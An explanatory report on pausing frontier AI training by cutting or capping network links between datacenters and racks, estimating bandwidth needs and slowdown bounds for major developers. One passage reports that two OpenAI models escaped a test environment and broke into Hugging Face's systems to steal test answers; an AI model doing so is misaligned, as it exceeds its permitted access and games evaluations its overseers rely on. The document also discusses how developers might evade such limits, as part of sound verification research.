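# Cutting the network links between datacenters to pause frontier AI training

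## How training and inference use networks, and where the idea of a cut comes from

Cutting the network links between datacenters is a proposed way to pause the training of the largest AI models while leaving existing models switched on. The same chips train models and run them, but training a very large model keeps tens of thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, while answering a question with a finished model takes a much smaller group that needs almost nothing from the others. Cutting or throttling the right links should therefore stall training while chatbots and coding assistants keep working. Researchers have written about versions of this idea since 2024, mostly as a way for rival countries to check on each other. In 2026, companies that build the strongest models began publicly calling for some means of slowing down together, which made the idea less academic.

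The target is frontier training, which means training a model at or beyond the size and ability of the strongest existing ones.

### Why training needs the network and inference mostly doesn't

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts the weights. In pretraining, the first stage and usually the one that requires the most communication, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous amount of data, and the training software calculates how to change every weight to make the predictions slightly better. The set of changes calculated from one batch of data is called the gradient. It contains one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model.

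A single copy of the model would take far too long to get through all that data. Developers therefore run many copies at once and give each a different slice. Every copy begins a step with identical weights. It runs its slice forward through the model to get predictions, then works backward to get its own gradient. Then comes the part that matters here: the copies pool their gradients, in an operation that engineers call an all-reduce, and each ends up holding the same average. Each applies that average to its weights, and all the copies are identical again. With N copies and gradients g₁ to g_N, the simplest form of the update is:

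new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets how big a step to take. Real training runs use more elaborate rules, but they still sum the gradients from all the copies, so no copy can complete an ordinary step until the gradients of all the others have arrived. This process repeats many thousands of times. If the copies permanently stopped pooling their gradients, their weights would diverge and the developer would end up with many poorly trained models.

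One copy of a big model doesn't fit on one chip. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, while an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore split each copy over dozens of chips, sometimes a hundred or more. Those chips constantly pass intermediate results back and forth during both training and inference, so anyone who wants to keep models running can't cut that traffic.

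Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Each copy of the model takes in a question and produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Copies answering different questions don't need to exchange data with each other. Their inputs and outputs are mostly text, which needs very little bandwidth.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the network traffic that training and inference need for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. In each training step, a copy of the model must send about 1.3 terabytes of gradients and receive the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, which the paper offers only as a reasonable order of magnitude, that averages more than 250 gigabytes per second. For inference, the paper considers a group of 72 chips, each producing 10,000 tokens per second, which is at the high end for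 current hardware. At two bytes per token, the group needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. Training therefore needs well over a hundred thousand times as much bandwidth as inference, and it would still need far more if the guesses behind that ratio were off by a factor of ten.

They also measured the traffic between two rented servers, each with two older Nvidia chips, joined by an ordinary high-speed Ethernet link. Further training of two small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second across the link on average, while answering text requests sent around 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation used the most bandwidth of any kind of inference, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second. The one real exception was loading a model onto the chips, which briefly produced much heavier traffic. The test was far smaller than a frontier cluster, and Aaron Scher, who supervised the project,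 had co-written an earlier proposal for such limits. Still, the measured ratio agrees with the calculated one, and the reason for the gap doesn't depend on the size of the test, since copies of a model must pool their gradients during training but don't need to pool their answers during inference.

The idea of a cut depends on training being done in the usual way. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips work alone for many steps and exchange updates only occasionally, shrinks the gap between the network needs of training and inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name such methods as the main threat to the idea. Reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, also blurs the line between training and inference. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favor what worked. Producing the attempts is inference, even though its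 purpose is training.

### Four levels of network

A datacenter full of AI chips has several networks, and they differ in speed by factors of hundreds or thousands.

The fastest level of the network is inside the rack, a cabinet that can hold about 72 chips in recent designs. Even the older Nvidia A100 chips that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used come in better-connected versions that can exchange about 600 gigabytes per second with their neighbors. This level carries the traffic within a copy of the model, which is the traffic that both training and inference need.

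The backend network joins the racks within a site, meaning one datacenter or one campus of adjoining datacenter buildings. Many AI clusters use a high-speed networking technology called InfiniBand for this network, and the essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives its speed between server racks as roughly 400 gigabytes per second. The backend network carries gradients, and also some traffic within a copy when the copy is too big for one rack. Manufacturers design this equipment with pooling in mind. In *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, NVIDIA advertises InfiniBand switches that do part of the pooling while the data is in transit, which doubles the bandwidth available for it. AMD's reference design for clusters of 1,024 to 8,192 chips uses two or three tiers of switches for the backend network alone.

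The frontend network is slower and more conventional. It connects the racks to storage and the outside world, and carries users' requests and the answers to them, training data, software and saved copies of the weights. Inference depends on it completely. Network engineers call traffic in and out of a cluster "north-south". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring this traffic, treats the datacenter's connection to the outside as a chokepoint because everything that enters or leaves the cluster must pass through it.

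The last type, inter-site links, are fiber connections between two sites. The operator usually owns or leases them. They carry backups, new models being sent to the sites that will serve them, and user requests that a busy site passes to a quieter one. When a developer trains one model across several sites at once, they also carry gradients, which is the reason for wanting to cut them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, already expected that advances in distributed training would let many datacenters "effectively act as one".

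### One idea, two versions

The simplest version of the idea leaves every copy of a model intact and cuts the connections between copies. Each copy can still answer questions, but the copies can no longer combine gradients fast enough to train. The connections can be cut in two places, and nearly every effect of the cut depends on which is chosen.

One version of the cut severs or throttles only the links between sites. The backend network inside each site stays at full speed, so each site can still train whatever its own chips can handle. The stricter version also limits traffic between racks. This divides a site into pods, small groups of chips (often one rack each) that have fast links to each other but can exchange very little data with anything outside the pod. The limit might come from replacing fast cables with slow ones, or from a bandwidth cap, an enforced ceiling on how much data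 a link may carry per second.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and a training run that would keep them all busy for 100 days. If the chips sit in four equal campuses and someone cuts the links between them, one campus can do the run by itself in about 400 days. If they all sit on one campus, the cut doesn't delay the run. If the chips are instead split into pods of 100, a single pod working alone would need 100,000 days, about 274 years. Pods could still swap occasional updates, so a determined developer would do better than that, but the slowdown factor (how many times longer the run takes on the same chips) would still be far greater than four.

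Limiting the links between racks is stricter, but it requires work on the cabling or switches of every building that holds enough AI chips to matter, whereas a cut between sites involves a limited number of fiber routes. The stricter limit could also break inference for a model whose copies each span several racks.

Almost all published work concerns the stricter version. The hundred-thousand-fold gap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin found is in the traffic between servers, and a cut between sites leaves the cables between those servers in place. Their results are good evidence that inference can run with very little outside bandwidth, but not that cutting inter-site links would stop a frontier training run. That depends on whether the run needed a second site.

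### Where the proposal comes from

The idea grew out of arms control more than network engineering. If two governments agreed not to train more powerful models, each would want to know whether the other was cheating, but neither would want foreign inspectors reading its code. In writing on the subject, the prover is the party that must show it complies, and the verifier is the party that checks. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's setup, the prover is the AI developer, which owns the machines and reports on its network use, and the verifier is an auditor who sets the limit and supplies the monitoring tools. In an agreement between countries, each government would be both prover and verifier.

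A limit on bandwidth suits this relationship rather well, because the verifier needs to know how much data crosses a link and how fast, but doesn't need to inspect the content. This is less intrusive than asking a company to hand over its training code or a log of its customers' questions.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit the first version of the idea to Kulp and colleagues (2024), who proposed a "fixed set" of a few chips that are tightly networked together and hard to network with any others. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart developed the idea as one of many possible checks on an agreement between the United States and China. Their example was a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a connection to the outside that was fast enough for the text that inference sends and receives, but too slow for gradients. They thought this would probably need only minor changes to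 existing technology, plus physical access to the chips and continued monitoring, whereas most of the other mechanisms in their survey needed years of research first. But they warned that distributed training might force verifiers to monitor even fairly small datacenters.

Scher then drafted a full treaty with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long argued that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Under the proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training but keep current, safe applications of AI available (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A network cut fits both aims better than an order to switch the datacenters off.

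The version that reached the widest audience is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors present it as a recommendation and say they don't expect events to go this way. In the scenario, the two governments strike a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan begins with each country declaring its computing infrastructure and the whole world pausing new training runs, probably with the help of inference-only verification. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines this as a set of mechanisms for establishing that monitored chips run only permitted models. Limits on network traffic are one of several such mechanisms. The pause is temporary, and training later resumes under rules that open all AI research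 to inspection.

Semafor's columnist liked much of Plan A but thought its view of world leaders read "a bit like a fairy tale." Still, by then the idea of pausing training while leaving inference running no longer had to be explained from scratch, and AI companies had their own reasons to be interested in it.

### Why it became a practical question in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on AI systems that help to build their successors. The essay reported that Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It argued that full automation of AI research might come sooner than most institutions are ready for, and that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier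 did the same and everyone could verify it, since a company that stopped alone would mostly change who was in front.

The essay also acknowledges that checking would be hard, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and the chips have many legitimate uses. Anyone who secretly kept training while others paused could take the lead. Favaro and Clark pointed out that past arms control regimes took decades to build, and they didn't think that much time was available.

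Many people doubted Anthropic's motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the essay appeared three days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public and five days before it released two new frontier models. Others disputed the premise, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought Anthropic had overstated how close self-improving AI was. These objections concern whether a pause is wise or sincere, not whether one could technically work. Events in July drew attention to that technical question anyway.

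That month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, linked the alarm over this incident to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that staff of the leading companies published on July 28. The signers warned that AI capabilities might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" needed to change the pace deliberately (text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The statement first had 1,224 signers,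 including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers a few days later.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their statement does not contain the word "verify". The demand for verification comes from Anthropic's June essay and from the experts Nolan consulted, who said the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could confirm a slowdown was happening. The demand became explicit in September, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on its website. The writers called on all frontier labs to set up a pacing framework that third parties could verify independently. Within days, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough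 to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

By the autumn, people wanted a way to slow AI development, but few tools existed for doing so. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described the engineers working on the problem as a small group. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimated that the monitoring technology for Plan A was one to two years away. In December, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training at that point would probably mean shutting datacenters down entirely and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off.

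Shutting down AI datacenters would take away services that more than a billion people use, which would be hard for any government to do. Disconnecting or throttling network cables seems like a way to pause training without losing those services, and the cables between sites seem the easiest to reach. How much cutting them would achieve depends on how many frontier training runs span more than one site.

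## Finding out which training runs depend on links between datacenters

Anyone who orders a cut between sites first has to find out where each large run takes place, how many sites it uses, and how much of it a single site could do alone. Developers rarely publish this, but they publish a good deal about their networks, partly because they sell access to them. Outside researchers also estimate the size of the sites from satellite images and building permits. These sources show that several companies have built the means to train across sites, and they can be used to calculate the most that a cut could slow a run down. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a particular run needed the links.

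### Multi-site training up to 2024

Training across sites is a few years old. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, September 2024) reported that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra, its largest first-generation Gemini model, across multiple datacenters. At the time, the leading training clusters had about 100,000 chips, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were carrying out plans to spread large runs over several campuses. Power, permits and construction time limited how fast any one campus could grow.

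Google was ahead in training across several campuses. Its software could already split a run over campuses in a region while keeping all copies of the model synchronized. It had three campuses about 15 miles apart around Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Patel and colleagues expected these four to form one training cluster with about a gigawatt of power by 2026, and three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to form another. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted to connect very large campuses across the country.

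Patel and colleagues saw distance as a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. They thought companies could soon reach about 5 petabits per second (5 million gigabits) between campuses in one region, enough to send all the weights of a 100-trillion-weight model in 0.64 seconds. But a signal takes at least 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and back by fiber. They thought this delay would make it hard to pool gradients at every step, so they expected distant campuses to pool their updates less often.

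### What companies have built since

In November 2025 Microsoft announced the second site in its Fairwater series of AI datacenters, near Atlanta, along with a dedicated fiber network to join it to the first, in Wisconsin, and later to others. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the network 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier. One manager called the result "a network of sites supporting that one job." But Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because nobody had reached the necessary scale. (Google's Gemini run may have stayed within one region, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier report.)

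The Wisconsin site, one of the two halves of the factory Microsoft had announced, was still under construction and couldn't have contributed much at that point anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the construction of AI datacenters, estimates that the site still had no working AI chips in January 2026. By mid-April it had the computing power of about 450,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, explain that electricity is far harder to move than data, so Google builds datacenters where it can get power and spreads AI work across them. Its new Virgo network joins up to 134,000 of its latest training chips at full speed and can extend over several datacenters. They say that with Google's software, up to a million such chips can work as one logical cluster. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network,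 Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, add that when a very large run spans several sites, Google joins them with its frontend network. That network also carries users' requests, so Google couldn't simply unplug it.

Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) explains that the clusters the company wanted no longer fit on its existing campuses, even counting undeveloped land next door. Meta looked for more sites nearby and began laying fiber to connect the sites. The first of these links are short enough to need no amplifier stations, which are used beyond 150 kilometers. A single pair of sites gets twice the capacity of the global backbone that Meta had built over the previous ten years.

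One product of this effort is Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster that will span several buildings in a region. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) puts the capacity between a pair of regions in its network at 16 to 48 petabits per second, three to ten times what Patel and colleagues had thought reasonable between neighboring campuses. At 16 petabits per second, sending the gradient of a model with a trillion weights (about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight) would take one millisecond, ignoring distance and overhead. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that Meta also plans to scale AI across regions hundreds of kilometers apart.

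Companies that can't design all this themselves can buy it. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) advertises Spectrum-XGS, networking equipment for training across distant datacenters, and claims that it makes communication between their chips 1.9 times as fast. This is a sales pitch and NVIDIA doesn't describe the comparison, but it probably wouldn't sell the equipment if no customers wanted to train this way.

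The boldest claim is about a national test network that China switched on in December 2025, which joins datacenters in 40 cities up to 2,000 kilometers apart. According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post that relays Chinese media reports, the pooled datacenters reach 98% of the efficiency of a single one. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, gave the example of a model with hundreds of billions of weights that takes 500,000 training steps. Each step takes about 16 seconds on this network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it. By those figures, the run would last about 93 days with the network and at least 208 days without it, or at least 2.25 times as long. Introl doesn't give the number of chips or the method behind the 98%, so the figure is best treated as a claim about what the network can do under good conditions, not as evidence that a Chinese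 developer has trained a frontier model this way.

Between them, these companies have clearly built the means to train across sites, but none of the announcements names a model that depended on it, and the same fiber has other uses. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company also uses its network to assign different kinds of work to whichever site has free chips. Reinforcement learning can also use several sites, with much less traffic between them. The size of a link is still a useful clue. The text that inference sends would fill almost none of a 16-petabit connection, and backups seem unlikely to justify digging up that much ground. An investigator who found such a link would have good reason to ask the developer which runs had used it.

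### Single sites have grown too

The best evidence that frontier training doesn't need several sites is GPT-5.5. OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained the model, then its strongest, at its site in Abilene, Texas, but didn't specify whether every stage of training took place there. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 until at least late March 2026. OpenAI used about 1.74 million in total at the end of 2025, for everything from research to serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). So about a seventh of OpenAI's computing power was enough to train a frontier model, or at least to do the Abilene part of the training. If all the training happened there, cutting the links between OpenAI's sites wouldn't have delayed GPT-5.5.

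OpenAI lists Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater sites among the supercomputers it uses to train frontier models. We would expect the same list whether it trains one model on all of them together or a different model on each.

Abilene has since quadrupled in size, and it is no longer unusual. These are the largest sites in Epoch AI's latest estimates:

| Site | Main users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
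|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

These numbers are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says its power estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, and that one training run doesn't necessarily get a whole site. Still, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 2 alone now has more computing power than Anthropic used everywhere at the end of 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that a Google site would reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and that Meta's Hyperion would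 reach 3.7 million in January 2028. These dates may slip, since the same projections had Prometheus at a million by October 2026, well above the latest estimate.

Naci Cankaya, who designs systems for verifying agreements about AI, thinks sites of this size will probably remove the need to pretrain across datacenters, and regards such pretraining as an edge case. If that's right, cutting the links between sites will stop fewer and fewer training runs.

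About half of OpenAI's computing power went to serving users in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs. If final runs still took less than half of research computing power in 2025, they used on average less than a quarter of OpenAI's total, which is about what one large site can supply.

The computing power of the largest single site doubles every seven months, which is a factor of about 3.3 per year. OpenAI's total grew faster, by a factor of about 4 in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects about the same growth for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The article also estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five a year, though data for recent models are thin. At these rates the largest site isn't catching up with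 what a developer owns or rents, and a developer that wanted to use most of its chips for one model would still need several sites. An agreement would have to require developers to say, for each run, whether they want to use most of their chips for it.

### The most a cut could slow a run

We can calculate an upper limit on the effect of a cut without knowing much about the run. Suppose a run requires W H100-equivalent days of computation, and the developer has T H100-equivalents across all its sites, including L at the largest. If the run uses every chip and the links work perfectly, it takes W/T days.

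Now suppose someone makes a perfect cut, so that nothing at all passes between sites. The sites can no longer work on the same model together. The fastest option is to give the largest site the whole job, which takes W/L days. The slowdown factor is therefore at most:

(W / L) ÷ (W / T) = T / L

The size of the run cancels out. All that matters is how the developer's chips are spread over its sites.

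A fictional developer has six sites, which hold 600,000, 400,000, 350,000, 300,000, 200,000 and 150,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 million in all. It is training a model with one trillion weights, and the run would take 90 days on all six sites. The bound is 2,000,000 / 600,000, or about 3.3, so the largest site could finish the run alone in 300 days. The other 1.4 million H100-equivalents can't help with that model, but they can still serve users, and each site can train its own model.

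No site had 600,000 H100-equivalents until March 2026, so after a perfect cut this developer would still have a bigger site than any that existed at the start of that year.

The real slowdown would usually be smaller than 3.3. Training across sites loses some efficiency, so the original run would have been slower than the ideal one. At the 98% efficiency claimed for the Chinese network, the factor is still about 3.3, but if a quarter of the chips' work were wasted, it would be 2.5. The run also might not have used every chip. If it used only the three largest sites, which together have 1.35 million H100-equivalents, the factor is at most 2.25. If it needed only 500,000, it would fit in the largest site, and the cut would have no effect beyond the trouble of moving it there. Slow links that survive the cut could lower the factor further, since some training methods need very little communication.

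The slowdown could exceed the bound if the developer can't use all of its largest site for the run. The developer has to keep answering users' requests, and if half the chips at the largest site are used for that, the run takes 600 days. A developer with five other sites would presumably move most of that work to those sites.

The bound also changes as companies build. Suppose our developer opens a seventh site with 400,000 H100-equivalents. Its total grows to 2.4 million while its largest site stays the same, so the bound rises to 4. If the new site has 1 million instead, the bound is 3 million divided by 1 million, or 3. This is only slightly below the original 3.3, but the new site can finish the run alone in 180 days, whereas the largest original site needed 300. If the new site has 2 million, the bound is 2, and that site alone can finish the run in 90 days, the same time all six original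 sites would have taken with perfect links.

So T/L compares training after the cut with what the developer could have done at that moment with everything connected. It doesn't show whether training is slower than it was a year earlier. Even if a cut triples the length of a run today, the developer could do the same run at its original speed once a big enough site opens, unless the agreement also stops sites from growing.

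Applying the formula to real developers gives a wide range. The totals in this table are Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025, and the largest sites are those that Epoch AI tracked at that time:

| Developer | Total H100-equivalents | Largest single site | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | New Albany, 210,000 | 7.5 |
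| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 2.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 1 or 2, 280,000 each | 2.2 |

Anthropic had about 39% of its computing power on one campus in Indiana, so even a perfect cut could only have made a run there 2.5 times as long. Google's chips were much more scattered, so a cut could have slowed its runs the most. These upper bounds are rough. The total for Google DeepMind could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, and that range alone puts its bound between 4.8 and 12. OpenAI shares the Atlanta site with Microsoft, so its true bound may have been higher. The figures also include all the chips that were serving users. A cut that hit Google three times as hard as Anthropic would be awkward to negotiate, and Google could fairly object that it was being penalized for where it had found electricity.

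### What counts as one site

All of these bounds depend on what counts as a single site. For example, SpaceXAI's two Colossus datacenters are both in Memphis. The bound is 2.2 if they count as two sites. If they count as one, the cut leaves the link between them in place, so the bound falls to 1.1 and the cut has almost no effect.

Google's campuses around Omaha show the same problem on a larger scale. By mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated about 160,000 H100-equivalents at Council Bluffs, 140,000 at Omaha, 130,000 at Lincoln and 80,000 at Papillion. Together the four have about 510,000, more than three times as many as the largest alone. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranks the campuses separately, while SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the 2024 report on multi-site training, counts them as a single cluster.

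As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings as one datacenter if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart and share an owner or operator. That works for counting chips, but it doesn't show whether the chips can train together, and Epoch AI notes that the buildings may not share a network. Patel and colleagues used "campus" for buildings less than a kilometer apart and "region" for anything within 100 kilometers.

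Signal delay does not set a natural cutoff distance. At the speed of light in fiber, a round trip takes about a tenth of a millisecond over 10 kilometers and about one millisecond over 100. Both are short compared with a training step of several seconds, although a step can involve many exchanges. The equipment, however, changes with distance. Meta uses one kind of optical plug between buildings within about 3 kilometers of each other and another for up to 10 kilometers. For longer links, it needs more complex equipment that combines many signals on each fiber and amplifies them. An inspector could use these differences to tell what a cable is for, but they reflect cost and convenience, and Meta built the longer links despite them.

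In the six-site example, suppose the two largest sites are 15 kilometers apart. If an agreement treats them as one site, the developer keeps a connected block of 1 million H100-equivalents, the bound falls from 3.3 to 2, and the run takes 180 days. If the third-largest site is 80 kilometers away and the agreement defines a site as everything within 100 kilometers, the block grows to 1.35 million and the bound falls to about 1.5. A distance limit would also give developers a reason to build sites just within it.

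A very narrow definition has the opposite effect. If no single building holds more than 150,000 H100-equivalents and the agreement treats each building as a site, the bound rises to 13 and the 90-day run takes more than three years. But buildings a few hundred meters apart often share a backend network, so inspectors would have to enter each campus and sort through its internal cabling. Such work is much of what makes the stricter rack-level limits difficult. Negotiators could avoid arguing over distances by naming the buildings that may stay connected to each other and requiring all other links between buildings to be cut. They would then have to settle how much computing power each developer may keep in one connected block.

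## Choosing which links to cut and how much traffic to allow

Once an agreement defines what counts as one site, it also has to specify which links to cut and how much traffic to allow. The least restrictive option is to cut the links between sites and leave everything inside them unchanged. Plan A also removes the backend network, which is the fastest connection between racks in the same building. The strictest option caps the traffic of every rack or pod at roughly what inference needs.

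The slowdown in training from each option can mostly be calculated. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip rack needs about 1.4 megabytes per second to answer text requests. Limited to that bandwidth, the rack would take 11 days to send the 1.3 terabytes of gradients from one training step of DeepSeek-R1.

Training software can also send updates at one byte (8 bits) per weight instead of two. An update for a model with a trillion weights is then 1 terabyte, which takes a little over eight days to send at 1.4 megabytes per second.

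### Cutting only the links between sites

Cutting the links between sites stops them from pooling gradients at full speed. In the six-site example, even a perfect cut makes a run at most 3.3 times as long. Work inside each site, including training, continues as before.

Cutting the links between sites leaves the network within each site intact, and a single site can hold a cluster built to train frontier models. SemiAnalysis describes the wiring of such clusters, with 100,000 H100 chips each. Builders join the chips within a building using copper cables or cheap short-range optics, then join these "islands" to each other using longer-range optics. Longer-range optics are expensive, so there is less bandwidth between islands than within them.

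Cutting the links between datacenters is attractive because it's cheap, since it involves a limited number of fiber routes. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that devices to copy or record traffic would cost less than 0.01% of what the datacenter costs if installed at the edge of a site, and roughly 0.2% to 1.5% if installed inside it. Recording traffic isn't the same job as cutting it, but both require someone to deal with every cable, so working inside the site probably costs at least 20 times as much as working at its edge.

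The operator would lose fast backups, quick delivery of new models and the ability to pass requests from a busy site to a quieter one. These losses would matter, but a company could tolerate them for a while. The bigger problem is that every site has to stay on the internet so people can use the models there. Data that can no longer travel over the private fiber may go over that public connection instead.

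### Why a cap on a whole site is too loose

Capping each site's total traffic at what its users need would still leave a large site enough bandwidth to carry training updates. The following estimate is a new calculation that extends Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure for one rack to a whole site.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts a rack at about 100 H100-equivalents. On that basis, the largest site in the six-site example, with 600,000 H100-equivalents, has 6,000 racks. If all of them serve users at 1.4 megabytes per second, the site needs:

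6,000 × 1.4 MB/s ≈ 8.4 GB/s

A rate of 8.4 gigabytes per second is tiny by these companies' standards. Meta's links between regions carry at least 16 petabits per second, about 240,000 times as much. But 8.4 gigabytes per second is still enough to send a 1-terabyte update in two minutes.

A single rack with its own cap of 1.4 megabytes per second would need more than eight days to send the same update. The site can send it 6,000 times faster because the cap applies only at its edge. The backend network inside still works at full speed, so the racks can add up their gradients and send out one total for the whole site. When every rack has its own cap, every copy of the model has to send its own update over a connection that slow.

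A two-minute exchange is still too slow for ordinary training. If each step takes ten seconds of computation and the sites must then wait two minutes for each other, the run takes about 13 times as long, and the developer would do better to train at the largest site alone. But low-communication training might exchange updates only once every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes. A two-minute exchange would then add about 2% to the training time. Even if inference took up 90% of the allowance, each exchange would take only 20 minutes.

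Lowering the cap doesn't help much, because it would interrupt service to users before it stopped this kind of training. A site that serves images or video would need a higher cap, which makes the problem worse. The smallest of the six sites, with 1,500 racks, would need about eight minutes per update, which is also fast enough for this training.

Cutting private links does little to stop a developer who is willing to change training methods, unless the agreement also limits traffic by destination or by rack. A limit by destination would let a site send unlimited data to users but very little to other sites with AI chips. This fits inference, because answering questions rarely requires one AI site to send gigabytes per second to another. It would also suit Google, which can't unplug the network that joins its sites but could restrict which of them exchange large amounts of data over it.

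A determined developer could get around a limit based on where traffic is going, so this kind of limit seems better suited to a voluntary pause among companies that mostly want to comply than to a treaty between rival governments. It also doesn't prevent training that runs entirely within the largest site.

### Removing the backend network

Plan A, the scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, deals with training inside a site by physically removing the backend network. Each rack keeps its internal connections and its frontend link to the outside world.

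A modern rack can answer requests to a very large model without help from another rack. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) bases its calculations for a very large datacenter on Nvidia's GB200 racks, which each have 72 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, or nearly 14 terabytes in total. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model would take up about a fourteenth of that memory, and the rest could hold the working data for many conversations at once. The connections inside the rack run at 14.4 terabits per second per chip, which is fast enough for the chips to work on a request together.

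Removing the backend network isn't enough, though, because the frontend network is also fast. A rough estimate puts the backend at 4 terabytes per second per rack and the frontend at 1 terabyte per second. Scher and Thiergart use 400 gigabits per second as a typical speed between chips in a datacenter, and 72 chips at that speed make 3.6 terabytes per second, close to the backend estimate. The GB200 design has an 800-gigabit network card for each chip, which would double that total. (The 400 gigabytes per second between racks given earlier matches a server with eight 400-gigabit chips.) The frontend estimate is less certain and could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

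With those figures, a rack could send 1.3 terabytes of gradients over the backend in about a third of a second, or over the frontend in 1.3 seconds. Adding one second to a ten-second step would slow training slightly but not pause it. The frontend might get congested if every rack used it this way at once, but even at a hundredth of its speed the exchange would take a little over two minutes. Ordinary training would then take about 14 times as long, while low-communication training would barely slow down.

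So removing the backend has to go together with a cap on each rack's frontend traffic, set in megabytes per second, not gigabytes. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack would have about seven times the bandwidth it needs to serve text. Sending an 8-bit update of a trillion-weight model would take about 28 hours. If ordinary training took 10,000 steps and each required one such transfer, the transfers alone would take almost 32 years.

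The cap on the frontend network provides most of the restriction, but it accomplishes nothing while the backend network is open, because a rack with both can send data out through either. Removing the backend cables closes that second route. Capping both networks instead would mean installing trusted equipment on some of the fastest links in the building, which is harder than removing the cables.

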